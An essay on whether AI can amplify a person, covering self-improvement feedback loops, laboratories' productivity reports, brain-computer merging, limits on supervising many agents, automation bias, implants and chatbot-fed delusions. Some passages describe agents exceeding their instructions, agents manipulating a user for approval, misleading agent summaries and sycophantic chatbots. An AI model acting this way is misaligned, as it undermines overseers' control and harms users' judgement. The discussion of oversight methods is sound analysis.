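A human in the loop tends to hold k down. Suppose each round of improvement takes a person 15 hours of choosing what to try and judging the results, and leaves the system 5 per cent better. The system then improves exponentially, which means k = 1. For k to rise above 1, the rounds have to get shorter or the gains per round have to get larger as the system improves. The rounds can't get shorter while each one still takes the person 15 hours. Better machines might make the gains larger by suggesting better things to try, but people usually find the easiest improvements first, and then the gain per round shrinks and k drops below 1.

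How much the person slows progress depends on how they use their time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a loop with a delay between making an improvement and that improvement speeding up research. In this model, people can keep a substantial role in the work without weakening the loop much, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. For example, an engineer who reads all forty reports slows the loop far more than one who knows which three to read.

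Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses an example from physics to show how much a delay can matter. In the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. (Physicists also call this number k, but it isn't the exponent in the growth model, since here any value above 1 gives exponential growth.) The reaction sustained itself only because of the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are released late, so it doubled every two minutes. If prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had produced the same multiplication on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

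Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about minds. He also mentions that, unlike uranium, which doesn't try to push out the control rod, an intelligent system or a company will look for a way around an obstacle. If a laboratory's agents sit idle for two days each week while a person decides what they should do next, the laboratory has a strong incentive to let a machine decide.

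There is a problem with the idea that an amplified individual could pull away for good. As long as every round of improvement needs her judgement, the loop can't run much faster than she does. Once machines supply the judgement too, the loop may become strong enough to make the lead last, but her only role would then be as the system's owner.

### Is k above 1 yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. In the paper's growth model, this happens when k > 1, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms that train AI models. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same ability with half the computing.

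Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research, which finds better algorithms. In a simplified version of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency

The product is a different quantity from k, but it exceeds 1 exactly when k does, as long as better algorithms don't already cause an acceleration without help from AI.

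They put the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Tripling a model's training efficiency should add about seven points to its score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again without more hiring or chips, so each point must add about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

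Nobody has properly measured the second number. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A tripling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 85 per cent, but keeping up the pace of progress would take a rise of 200 per cent. On these figures, progress would slow if laboratories stopped adding people and chips.

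The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. It also refers to what people produce, and total research effort will have risen by less because research needs computing as well as labour. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only 4 or 5 per cent per point.

But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which agents became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine researchers call the calculation very loose and say an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

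Even if k passes 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can take the total past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, and starts from researchers' common complaint that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. A rival who starts later can find the same easy improvements, so a leader whose spurt has ended should expect others to catch up.

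Money can strengthen the loop. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously happening at individual firms. This could also prolong a lead, because competitors would find a data centre harder to copy than an idea.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published self-reported figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Both companies sell the models they assessed.

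The fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. This comes close to the feedback loop itself, because a laboratory can use faster training to build its next model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was,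 and that it doesn't carry over to real training runs.

The company also tried to measure research judgement, which the person working with the model is supposed to supply. It asked the models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So a model may already be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but a laboratory that always let it overrule its researchers would lose many of their good decisions.

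By August 2026 Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured. These figures measure who does the work, but to estimate k we would need to know how much faster the work produces better models.

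OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, but the company's computing supply had also grown a great deal, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

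Together, these reports make it likely that k has risen, though it could still be below 1. They are also about companies, and the engineer who rents forty agents plays no important part in this loop. Her work doesn't improve the model behind the agents, and when a better model comes out, her competitors can rent it too. She does have a small loop of her own, made up of the rules, checks and tools she writes for her agents, which she can keep secret. But if these account for 1 per cent of her progress, Yudkowsky's calculation about Engelbart applies to her unchanged.

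Researchers inside a laboratory are closer to the loop, and some use it much more than others. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on agents, at public prices, and those in the top tenth were each spending more than $7,000. A researcher in the top tenth may well be far ahead of her colleagues, but her discoveries go into the company's models, which her colleagues also use.

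## Does the person stay in command of the machines?

A researcher who spends $7,000 a day on agents starts far more work than she could read, which makes it hard for her to stay in command of them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have suggested that people could compete with AI by merging with it.

### The argument for merging

Musk's version is about speed. According to muskwiki, an unofficial collection of his statements, he was already describing people as "bandwidth limited" in 2016. By 2024 he was comparing them to trees. People communicate so slowly by a computer's standards, he suggested, that an AI would find it as hard to know what they want as we find it with a tree. He thought a much higher output rate could "better align collective human will with AI". His argument is roughly this:

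1. An AI can act on people's wishes only as far as it knows what they are.
2. People express their wishes far too slowly for a fast AI.
3. A direct link to the brain would let them express much more.
4. So a direct link would keep what the AI does closer to what people want.

Musk repeated the conclusion in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against Altman. He testified that "AI-human symbiosis" could produce an AI better for humanity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*.

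Altman argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that if humans and a more intelligent species both want to be dominant, they will fight over it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile reading of the essay, quotes his wish for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which is more sympathetic, quotes his alternative, that people turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the short program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Altman left open what merging would involve. People might put electrodes in their brains or just become close friends with a chatbot, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", as The Debrief reports.

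The most recent claims are weaker. When OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs in January 2026, it wrote that technology becomes more powerful and more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express intent, which can be true even of a technology nobody controls. In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he added, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. If he is right, people might be able to use a brain link to tell the AI exactly what they want but have no way to make it comply.

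Altman's argument has a different gap, since being on the same team doesn't determine who leads it. When a large company takes over a small one, the two stop competing, but the small company's managers rarely run the combined company.

### A faster route to the person

The main objection to merging is that a link which carries a person's wishes to an AI also lets the AI influence the person. If the AI's aims differ from the person's, a faster link makes it easier for the AI to get its way.

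Suppose the engineer with forty agents has an implant that picks up her reaction to each proposal before she puts it into words. Agents that share her aims could use this to drop bad ideas sooner. But agents rewarded in training for getting approval could use the same signal to find the wording she is least likely to object to. They could do this by reading her reactions and changing what appears on her screen, without writing anything to her brain.

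Musk has come close to making this objection himself. In *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain*, Shaikh quotes his prediction that "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system," the brain structures involved in emotion and memory. Altman, according to Gizmodo, supported his claim that the merge had already begun by pointing to social media algorithms that influence how people think and feel. That example is awkward for his case because people don't direct those algorithms, so the influence runs mostly from the machine to the person.

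Someone who favours merging can reasonably answer that an AI doesn't need an implant to influence people, because it can already use words and pictures. People who refuse the implant are still exposed, and they can only reply slowly. Engineers could also build a link that carries a lot out of the brain and very little in. Today's implants already read the brain much better than they write to it. And if an AI took its aims from one person's reactions, with corrections from moment to moment, it might never develop separate aims.

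This would help a lot with an AI that is willing but badly informed. If Ashby's machine proposed a police state, for instance, the user's immediate horror would be a useful correction. But the answer works only if training on a person's reactions produces an AI with that person's aims. It might instead produce one that is very good at getting favourable reactions, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first without the second. So a merge could make it easier to command an AI whose aims already roughly match the user's, but it can't create that match.

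### Ten responses to a thousand problems

Even agents with exactly the right aims make mistakes, and the engineer has to correct those mistakes. Ashby's law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits how much any controller can correct, whether it is a person, a thermostat or a government.

Suppose D different disturbances can occur and the controller has R different responses. Suppose also that each disturbance needs a different response, so that the same response to two disturbances leads to two different outcomes. The controller then can't hold the number of kinds of outcome below

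D / R

For example, the engineer's agents might go wrong in 1,000 ways, while the software she uses to manage them gives her ten responses, such as accepting the work, rejecting it or starting again. She must therefore use at least one response for 100 or more problems. Each of those problems leads to a different outcome, so she can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 1,000 / 10 = 100. To get the one outcome she wants every time, she would need 1,000 responses.

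This gives Musk's argument some support. Ashby concluded that a controller can't regulate more than its capacity to pass on information allows, so a person who can send more distinct messages can, in principle, correct more distinct faults. But she also has to work out which message to send. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, she can choose among about 1,000 responses once a second. If forty agents each raised a problem requiring such a choice every second, correcting them all would take about 400 bits per second, and she could deal with one in forty. Even at 50 bits per second, their highest figure, she could deal with only one in eight. Real agents raise problems less often, but those problems take much longer than a second to understand.

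There are several ways around the limit. Many faults share a remedy, so one well-chosen rule, like those Sumner wrote for Bun, can deal with many of them at once. The engineer may also not care which of the 100 outcomes she gets, for example if they are all layouts of the same correct program. The law limits the number of kinds of outcome, regardless of whether any of them is bad.

She can also have other agents find and correct the faults, as Sumner did. The coupled system may then have all the responses it needs, but the machines supply most of them. Her command depends on whether she can correct the checking agents. If they miss the same faults as the agents they check, she will see their approvals and have no reason to step in.

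### How many agents can one person direct?

Researchers who study the control of robots have measured a related limit. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can direct at once. If each robot runs alone for a time N and then needs attention for a time A, the number is

F = (N + A) / A

While the person attends to one agent, the others run alone. If each agent runs for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can direct, is (50 + 10) / 10 = 6. If each could run alone for eight hours, or 480 minutes, the same person could direct 49. The engineer needs agents that can run alone for six and a half hours to direct forty of them at ten minutes each.

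| Time alone | Attention needed | Agents one person can direct | Share of each cycle with the person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 | 17% |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 17 | 6% |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 49 | 2% |

The last column is one divided by the number of agents. By going from six agents to 49, the engineer gets about eight times the reach, and each agent gets about an eighth of the supervision. If she insisted on one minute of attention for every five minutes an agent worked, her fan-out would be six whether the agents ran for an hour or a week. She can direct more agents only if the attention she gives each one grows more slowly than the time it works, so she extends her reach by supervising a smaller share of the work.

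The formula also somewhat overestimates how many agents she can manage, because it assumes that they need her one at a time, at convenient moments. Mary Cummings and colleagues added the time W that a machine spends waiting for its operator, which changes the formula to N / (A + W) + 1. If each agent works alone for 50 minutes, needs ten minutes of attention and waits five minutes for it, fan-out drops from six to about four.

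A person can stay in command of work while seeing only part of it. A factory inspector who tests one item in fifty can tell whether a machine is badly adjusted. Suppose the engineer reads a random 2 per cent of her agents' changes. If 100 of all the changes contain the same fault, she has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). She can then correct the rule that caused it for every agent.

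A fault that appears only once has a 98 per cent chance of getting past her, and it may be the one that deletes a customer's records. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions. An agent may do this only once in a long run, in a part of the work that nobody was going to read, so random sampling is a poor defence. Limiting what the agents can reach works even when nobody is checking. For example, she could give them a copy of the records and no way to alter the original.

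### Do people keep checking?

These sums hold only if the engineer really checks the work during her ten minutes. People often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still dropped from 82 per cent to 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

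Warning people about the problem may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats most of the evidence of harm as an early signal because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

A person may also agree with a machine out of caution rather than laziness. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines an expert who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend that decision. Agreeing with the AI may seem safer. An engineer whose agents are usually right is in much the same position, because each time she stops them without good cause, she loses a day's work and may have to explain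 herself.

Less human checking can still give better results. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The number of cancers found between screenings was no higher. But the researchers had a reliable measure of success and compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening before recommending it, and few people who have cut back on reading their agents' code have done anything similar.

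### Nineteen doctors in Poland

A person who stops checking may also become worse at checking. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it.

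Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to allow time for the doctors to get used to the system. The share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

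On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. The AI seems to add about three points compared with other days in the same months, but the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had it. That drop could be due to chance. Still, if using a machine makes people worse at working without it, a test that compares their results with and without it will overstate how much it amplifies them, because part of the gain only makes up for lost skill.

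Critics have suggested several other explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani told the Science Media Centre that tiredness or a tighter schedule might explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the inspection. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjusting for the known differences may not remove all of their effect. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

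Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

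A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of roughly five percentage points.

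Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because people search less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it has gone. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An eye-tracking experiment fits this explanation, since doctors' gaze travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking suspected growths.

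If that is right, the doctors kept their skill and lost some of their vigilance. That would be good news for medicine but less reassuring for the engineer, because she uses her agents every day and won't get the Norwegian doctors' final phase unless she deliberately creates it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it.

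### When is the person still deciding?

The engineer is the one deciding only if a different judgement from her would change the result, and she can tell when a different judgement is called for. Her approval of a plan doesn't show this by itself, because if she approves everything the agents send her, good or bad, her approval makes no difference to what happens.

A company could test this by planting known faults in the work she reviews. Airport security software already tests staff this way by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. If she catches 18 of 20 planted faults, her approval is a meaningful check. If she catches only two, either someone else is making the decisions or no one is. The planted faults should include serious ones that appear only once, since she can miss those even if she reliably catches faults that the agents repeat.

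She also needs evidence that doesn't come only from the agents she is judging. A summary written by the agent that did the work may leave out what she would have objected to. She could find out that the summary is misleading by running tests she wrote herself, getting a second opinion from a different company's model or spending an hour reading the code. She also has to find out in time to act. If an agent sends the wrong letter to every customer on Tuesday and she discovers it on Friday, she can understand what happened but can no longer stop it.

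She can leave the agents to settle thousands of details and still be in command, provided that she sets the rules, can recognise a result that breaks them and can stop the work before the damage is permanent. By that standard, she might well command forty agents working on a program with thorough tests, but fail to command three negotiating contracts for her.

An implant changes less here than Musk's argument implies. It might let the engineer stop an agent a second sooner, which matters for a robotic arm or a car, but in most of her work the slow part is working out that something is wrong. As the machines get better at predicting her wishes, she will probably propose less and veto more. A veto is still a decision, as long as she would notice a proposal she ought to refuse and the agents haven't shaped her idea of what is worth refusing.

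## Would an amplified person stay sane and keep their values?

The engineer may be able to stop any of her forty agents in a second, but that veto protects nobody if years of working with them have made her paranoid or reckless. Some writers expect amplification to do this sort of damage. One of their oldest arguments is about changes to the brain itself and starts from evolution.

### If it helps, why don't we have it already?

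If a small chemical change made people cleverer with no drawback, a mutation would eventually have produced it, its carriers would have left more children, and everyone would have it by now. Since we don't, the change probably has a drawback we haven't noticed. For example, some drugs improve memory by raising the level of acetylcholine, which nerve cells use to signal to each other. The brain could make more acetylcholine by itself. Perhaps it doesn't because remembering more of one thing means forgetting another.

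Yudkowsky (1996) made an early version of this argument in *Algernon's Law*. Algernon is the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story who becomes more intelligent after surgery and then loses the gain. Yudkowsky described the brain as a local optimum, meaning that any small change would make it worse, even if some very different design would be better.

In 2009 Yudkowsky added that the parts of a brain are tuned to one another, so improving one changes the conditions in which all the others work. His main example was Williams syndrome, in which people lack a stretch of chromosome 7. The back of their cortex is unusually small, while the frontal part is largely spared. They often speak fluently but can't solve simple puzzles about shapes, and as children they don't show the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that signals from the frontal regions dominate because the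 regions that normally compete with them are smaller than usual. If he is right, a larger frontal cortex might change whom a person trusts as well as how well they think.

Yudkowsky worried most about a long series of changes. If each change had a 90 per cent chance of leaving the mind sound, the chance of staying sound through seven would be 48 per cent (0.9⁷). He thought the odds would get worse with each change, because each takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved for. Some forms of madness might also take a while to show, and a person whose goals shifted gradually might never notice.

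In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the argument into a test for proposed enhancements. The test is to explain why humans haven't already evolved the enhancement, and they accept three kinds of explanation.

The first is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious burden for people who were often short of food. A treatment that gave us more mental energy but required more calories would pass the test today. A drug that let us sleep less might not, since sleep does other things for the body that nobody fully understands.

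We may also want things that evolution didn't select for. Natural selection would never have favoured contraception, which greatly benefits many people. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Extra compassion might have harmed our ancestors, because enemies they spared could come back to fight them, but we might gladly accept that risk for the good of society.

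Lastly, evolution was unable to make some improvements. Bostrom and Sandberg think it could hardly have produced silicon chips to help neurons compute. It can also get stuck when the intermediate steps toward an improvement are harmful. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution couldn't get rid of the organ by shrinking it gradually, but a surgeon can remove it all at once. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) kept all three answers and renamed this one "evolutionary incapacity".

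### Do computers pass the test?

Bostrom and Sandberg count an enhancement as something evolution couldn't build only if evolution couldn't have produced its effect by any route. A laptop seems an obvious case. In an online discussion, *The evolutionary heuristic and rationality techniques*, one commenter put the internet and smartphones in this category, while another thought they belonged under changed trade-offs. The choice matters because evolution could perhaps have given us faster mental arithmetic without silicon. A calculator still passes the evolutionary heuristic, but mainly because hunter-gatherers rarely needed to count beyond five or ten.

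So the test gives little reason to distrust external computers as such, since they leave the brain's wiring and chemistry alone and the engineer can stop using them. But passing the test removes only one reason for suspicion. Our liking for sugar suited people who rarely found any, and it makes us ill now that sugar is easy to get. Our liking for approval may cause a similar problem, because it developed among people who got tired, disagreed and had interests of their own, and a machine can supply approval all day.

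An implant is a harder case because evolution couldn't have made the chip, yet it has to work with brain tissue that is adapted to working with other neurons. The usual reply is that brains adapt well if the change is slow. Many people recover abilities after a stroke because other regions take over some of the work. Brains didn't evolve for reading, since writing is only a few thousand years old, yet most people learn to read without losing their sanity. If surgeons made one modest change and waited several years before the next, the brain might adjust to that too.

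This is a good reply to the claim that every change must end in disaster. However, reading uses much of the brain's existing machinery for speech, and evolution has tested the brain's robustness only against the kinds of trouble our ancestors met. Lack of sleep or a slight chemical imbalance can bring on psychosis in someone who seemed well. A robust brain may also resist deliberate improvement, and then people who want a larger effect will push harder.

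### What electrodes have done to patients

Deep brain stimulation offers some evidence. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain, and a device like a heart pacemaker sends pulses through them. The treatment works well against tremor and stiffness in Parkinson's disease. The most common target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement and lies close to circuits involved in emotion and self-restraint, so stimulation could affect these too.

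In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual or apathetic after deep brain stimulation. In *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva (2024) reviewed 11 studies and found that depression was the most frequent psychiatric disorder afterwards. Some patients became manic.

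These cases don't show that stimulation usually makes people less stable. A German treatment guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, describes a study of 217 patients, 23 of whom had an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, before surgery. A year later, 22 of the 23 had recovered and eight patients had developed a new disorder, so the total fell from 23 to about nine.

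Much of the improvement probably came from lower drug doses. Parkinson's medication can itself cause gambling and hypersexuality, and patients need less of it once stimulation works. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* cites a 12-month study in which lower doses explained most of the early improvement, and patients with and without implants didn't differ significantly in the long run. But too low a dose can leave a patient apathetic.

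Whether stimulation changes personality is more disputed. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues found such changes in 21 of 64 papers and judged the evidence significant in only eight. Researchers have discussed the concern far more than they have measured it. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 texts on the ethics of stimulation; 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, and two contained quantitative data.

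Researchers have most often studied whether traits such as extraversion and agreeableness change. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found very little evidence that these traits change after deep brain stimulation. But most studies were too small to detect anything except strong effects, and only one was a randomised trial. In interviews, some patients reported feeling estranged from themselves after the operation, while others felt more like themselves. Averages can hide such differences. For example, if five patients become bolder and five become more timid by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

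Larger trials would give better estimates of the average personality change, but Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. A man whose tremor disappears may go back to work, argue more with his wife and stop needing her help. If his personality then seems different, the cause could be the current in his brain or the changes in his life.

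The record of electrical brain stimulation is mildly reassuring for a healthy person who wants to be amplified. Years of stimulation haven't fundamentally changed most patients' personalities, and doctors can usually deal with a bad reaction quickly by adjusting the settings. But these implants are designed to affect movement, and they affect emotion by accident. An implant designed to change judgement or motivation would act directly on the circuits we most want to protect.

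### Losing a working implant

The best-known case of harm to a person's sense of self involves an implant that read brain activity but sent nothing into the brain. *Embodiment and Estrangement* is based on interviews with six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of the implant for severe epilepsy. The implant learned each person's patterns and showed a seizure forecast on a handheld display.

One participant, Rita Leggett, came to feel that she and the device were one. It warned her early enough to take medication, which gave her a confidence she had never had before. When the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep the implant, but surgeons removed it. She said afterwards that she had lost part of herself. In Kitamura's model of brain add-ons, added brain tissue can threaten the user's identity but machines cannot. Leggett's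 experience is evidence against that assumption.

Other patients have had similar losses. A developer quoted in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* recalls the shock of a paralysed person who had trained for a long time to control a robotic exoskeleton and had to give it up when the trial ended. *The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of stimulation for severe depression in which participants who had improved could keep their implants only if they or a charitable donor paid. Without the device, their depression could return.

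Nobody knows how often implants are abandoned. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that a search of 734 articles found only seven about abandoned devices. In *How physician relationships with neurotechology companies impact clinical practice*, nearly half of a small group of doctors reported trouble because a manufacturer had closed, lost staff or ended support. Infection can also force surgeons to remove a working implant.

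An amplified person would therefore depend on a supplier for part of what they had come to think of as themselves. The engineer already rents her agents, but if she lost them now, she would probably miss them only as she would miss good colleagues.

### When the error feeds itself

Her agents can also affect her mind through an ordinary screen. Suppose her view of some matter contains an error. Each exchange with a machine turns the error into g times itself, and then adds 1 for fresh mistakes:

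new error = g × old error + 1

If she starts with no error, the results are:

| g | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | Grows without limit |

When g is below 1, the error settles at 1 / (1 − g), and talking to the machine more often only makes it settle sooner. When g is 1 or more, the error keeps growing with each round, and tight coupling means many more rounds in a day. A friend who asks "Are you sure?" lowers g, while a machine that agrees and supplies three further reasons raises it. In real life g changes from one exchange to the next, and a night's sleep or a hard fact can bring it down.

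Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured part of such a loop in experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. People chose "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, although the sets were balanced. An AI trained on these answers chose "sad" about 65 per cent of the time, because it had picked up the slight bias and exaggerated it. When other people then did the task while seeing that AI's answers, the share of the time they chose "sad" rose from about 50 per cent to about 56.

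The bias thus grew from three points in the first group to about six in the last. That would make g roughly 2, but only for one pass through the loop, and no bias of this kind can keep doubling for long. Answers from other people influenced participants much less. In another task, an accurate AI made people more accurate, so the effect can also be helpful.

Chatbots also flatter their users. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated that model more highly, which gives its developer a reason to keep it agreeable.

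### Delusions with a chatbot

In some people the loop seems to have gone much further. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep. Either can contribute to psychosis, so her doctors couldn't tell how much the chatbot had contributed. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London discussed more than a dozen other cases in 2025, mostly from press reports.

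Such case reports are good evidence that a chatbot can go along with a delusion and elaborate on it. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody writes case reports about the millions of people who use chatbots and stay well.

The available rates are low, and each measures something different. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of 800 million users, but many of these people would have been ill anyway. In Denmark, Sidse Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have harmed them, including 11 whose delusions appeared to have worsened. The true number could be much higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

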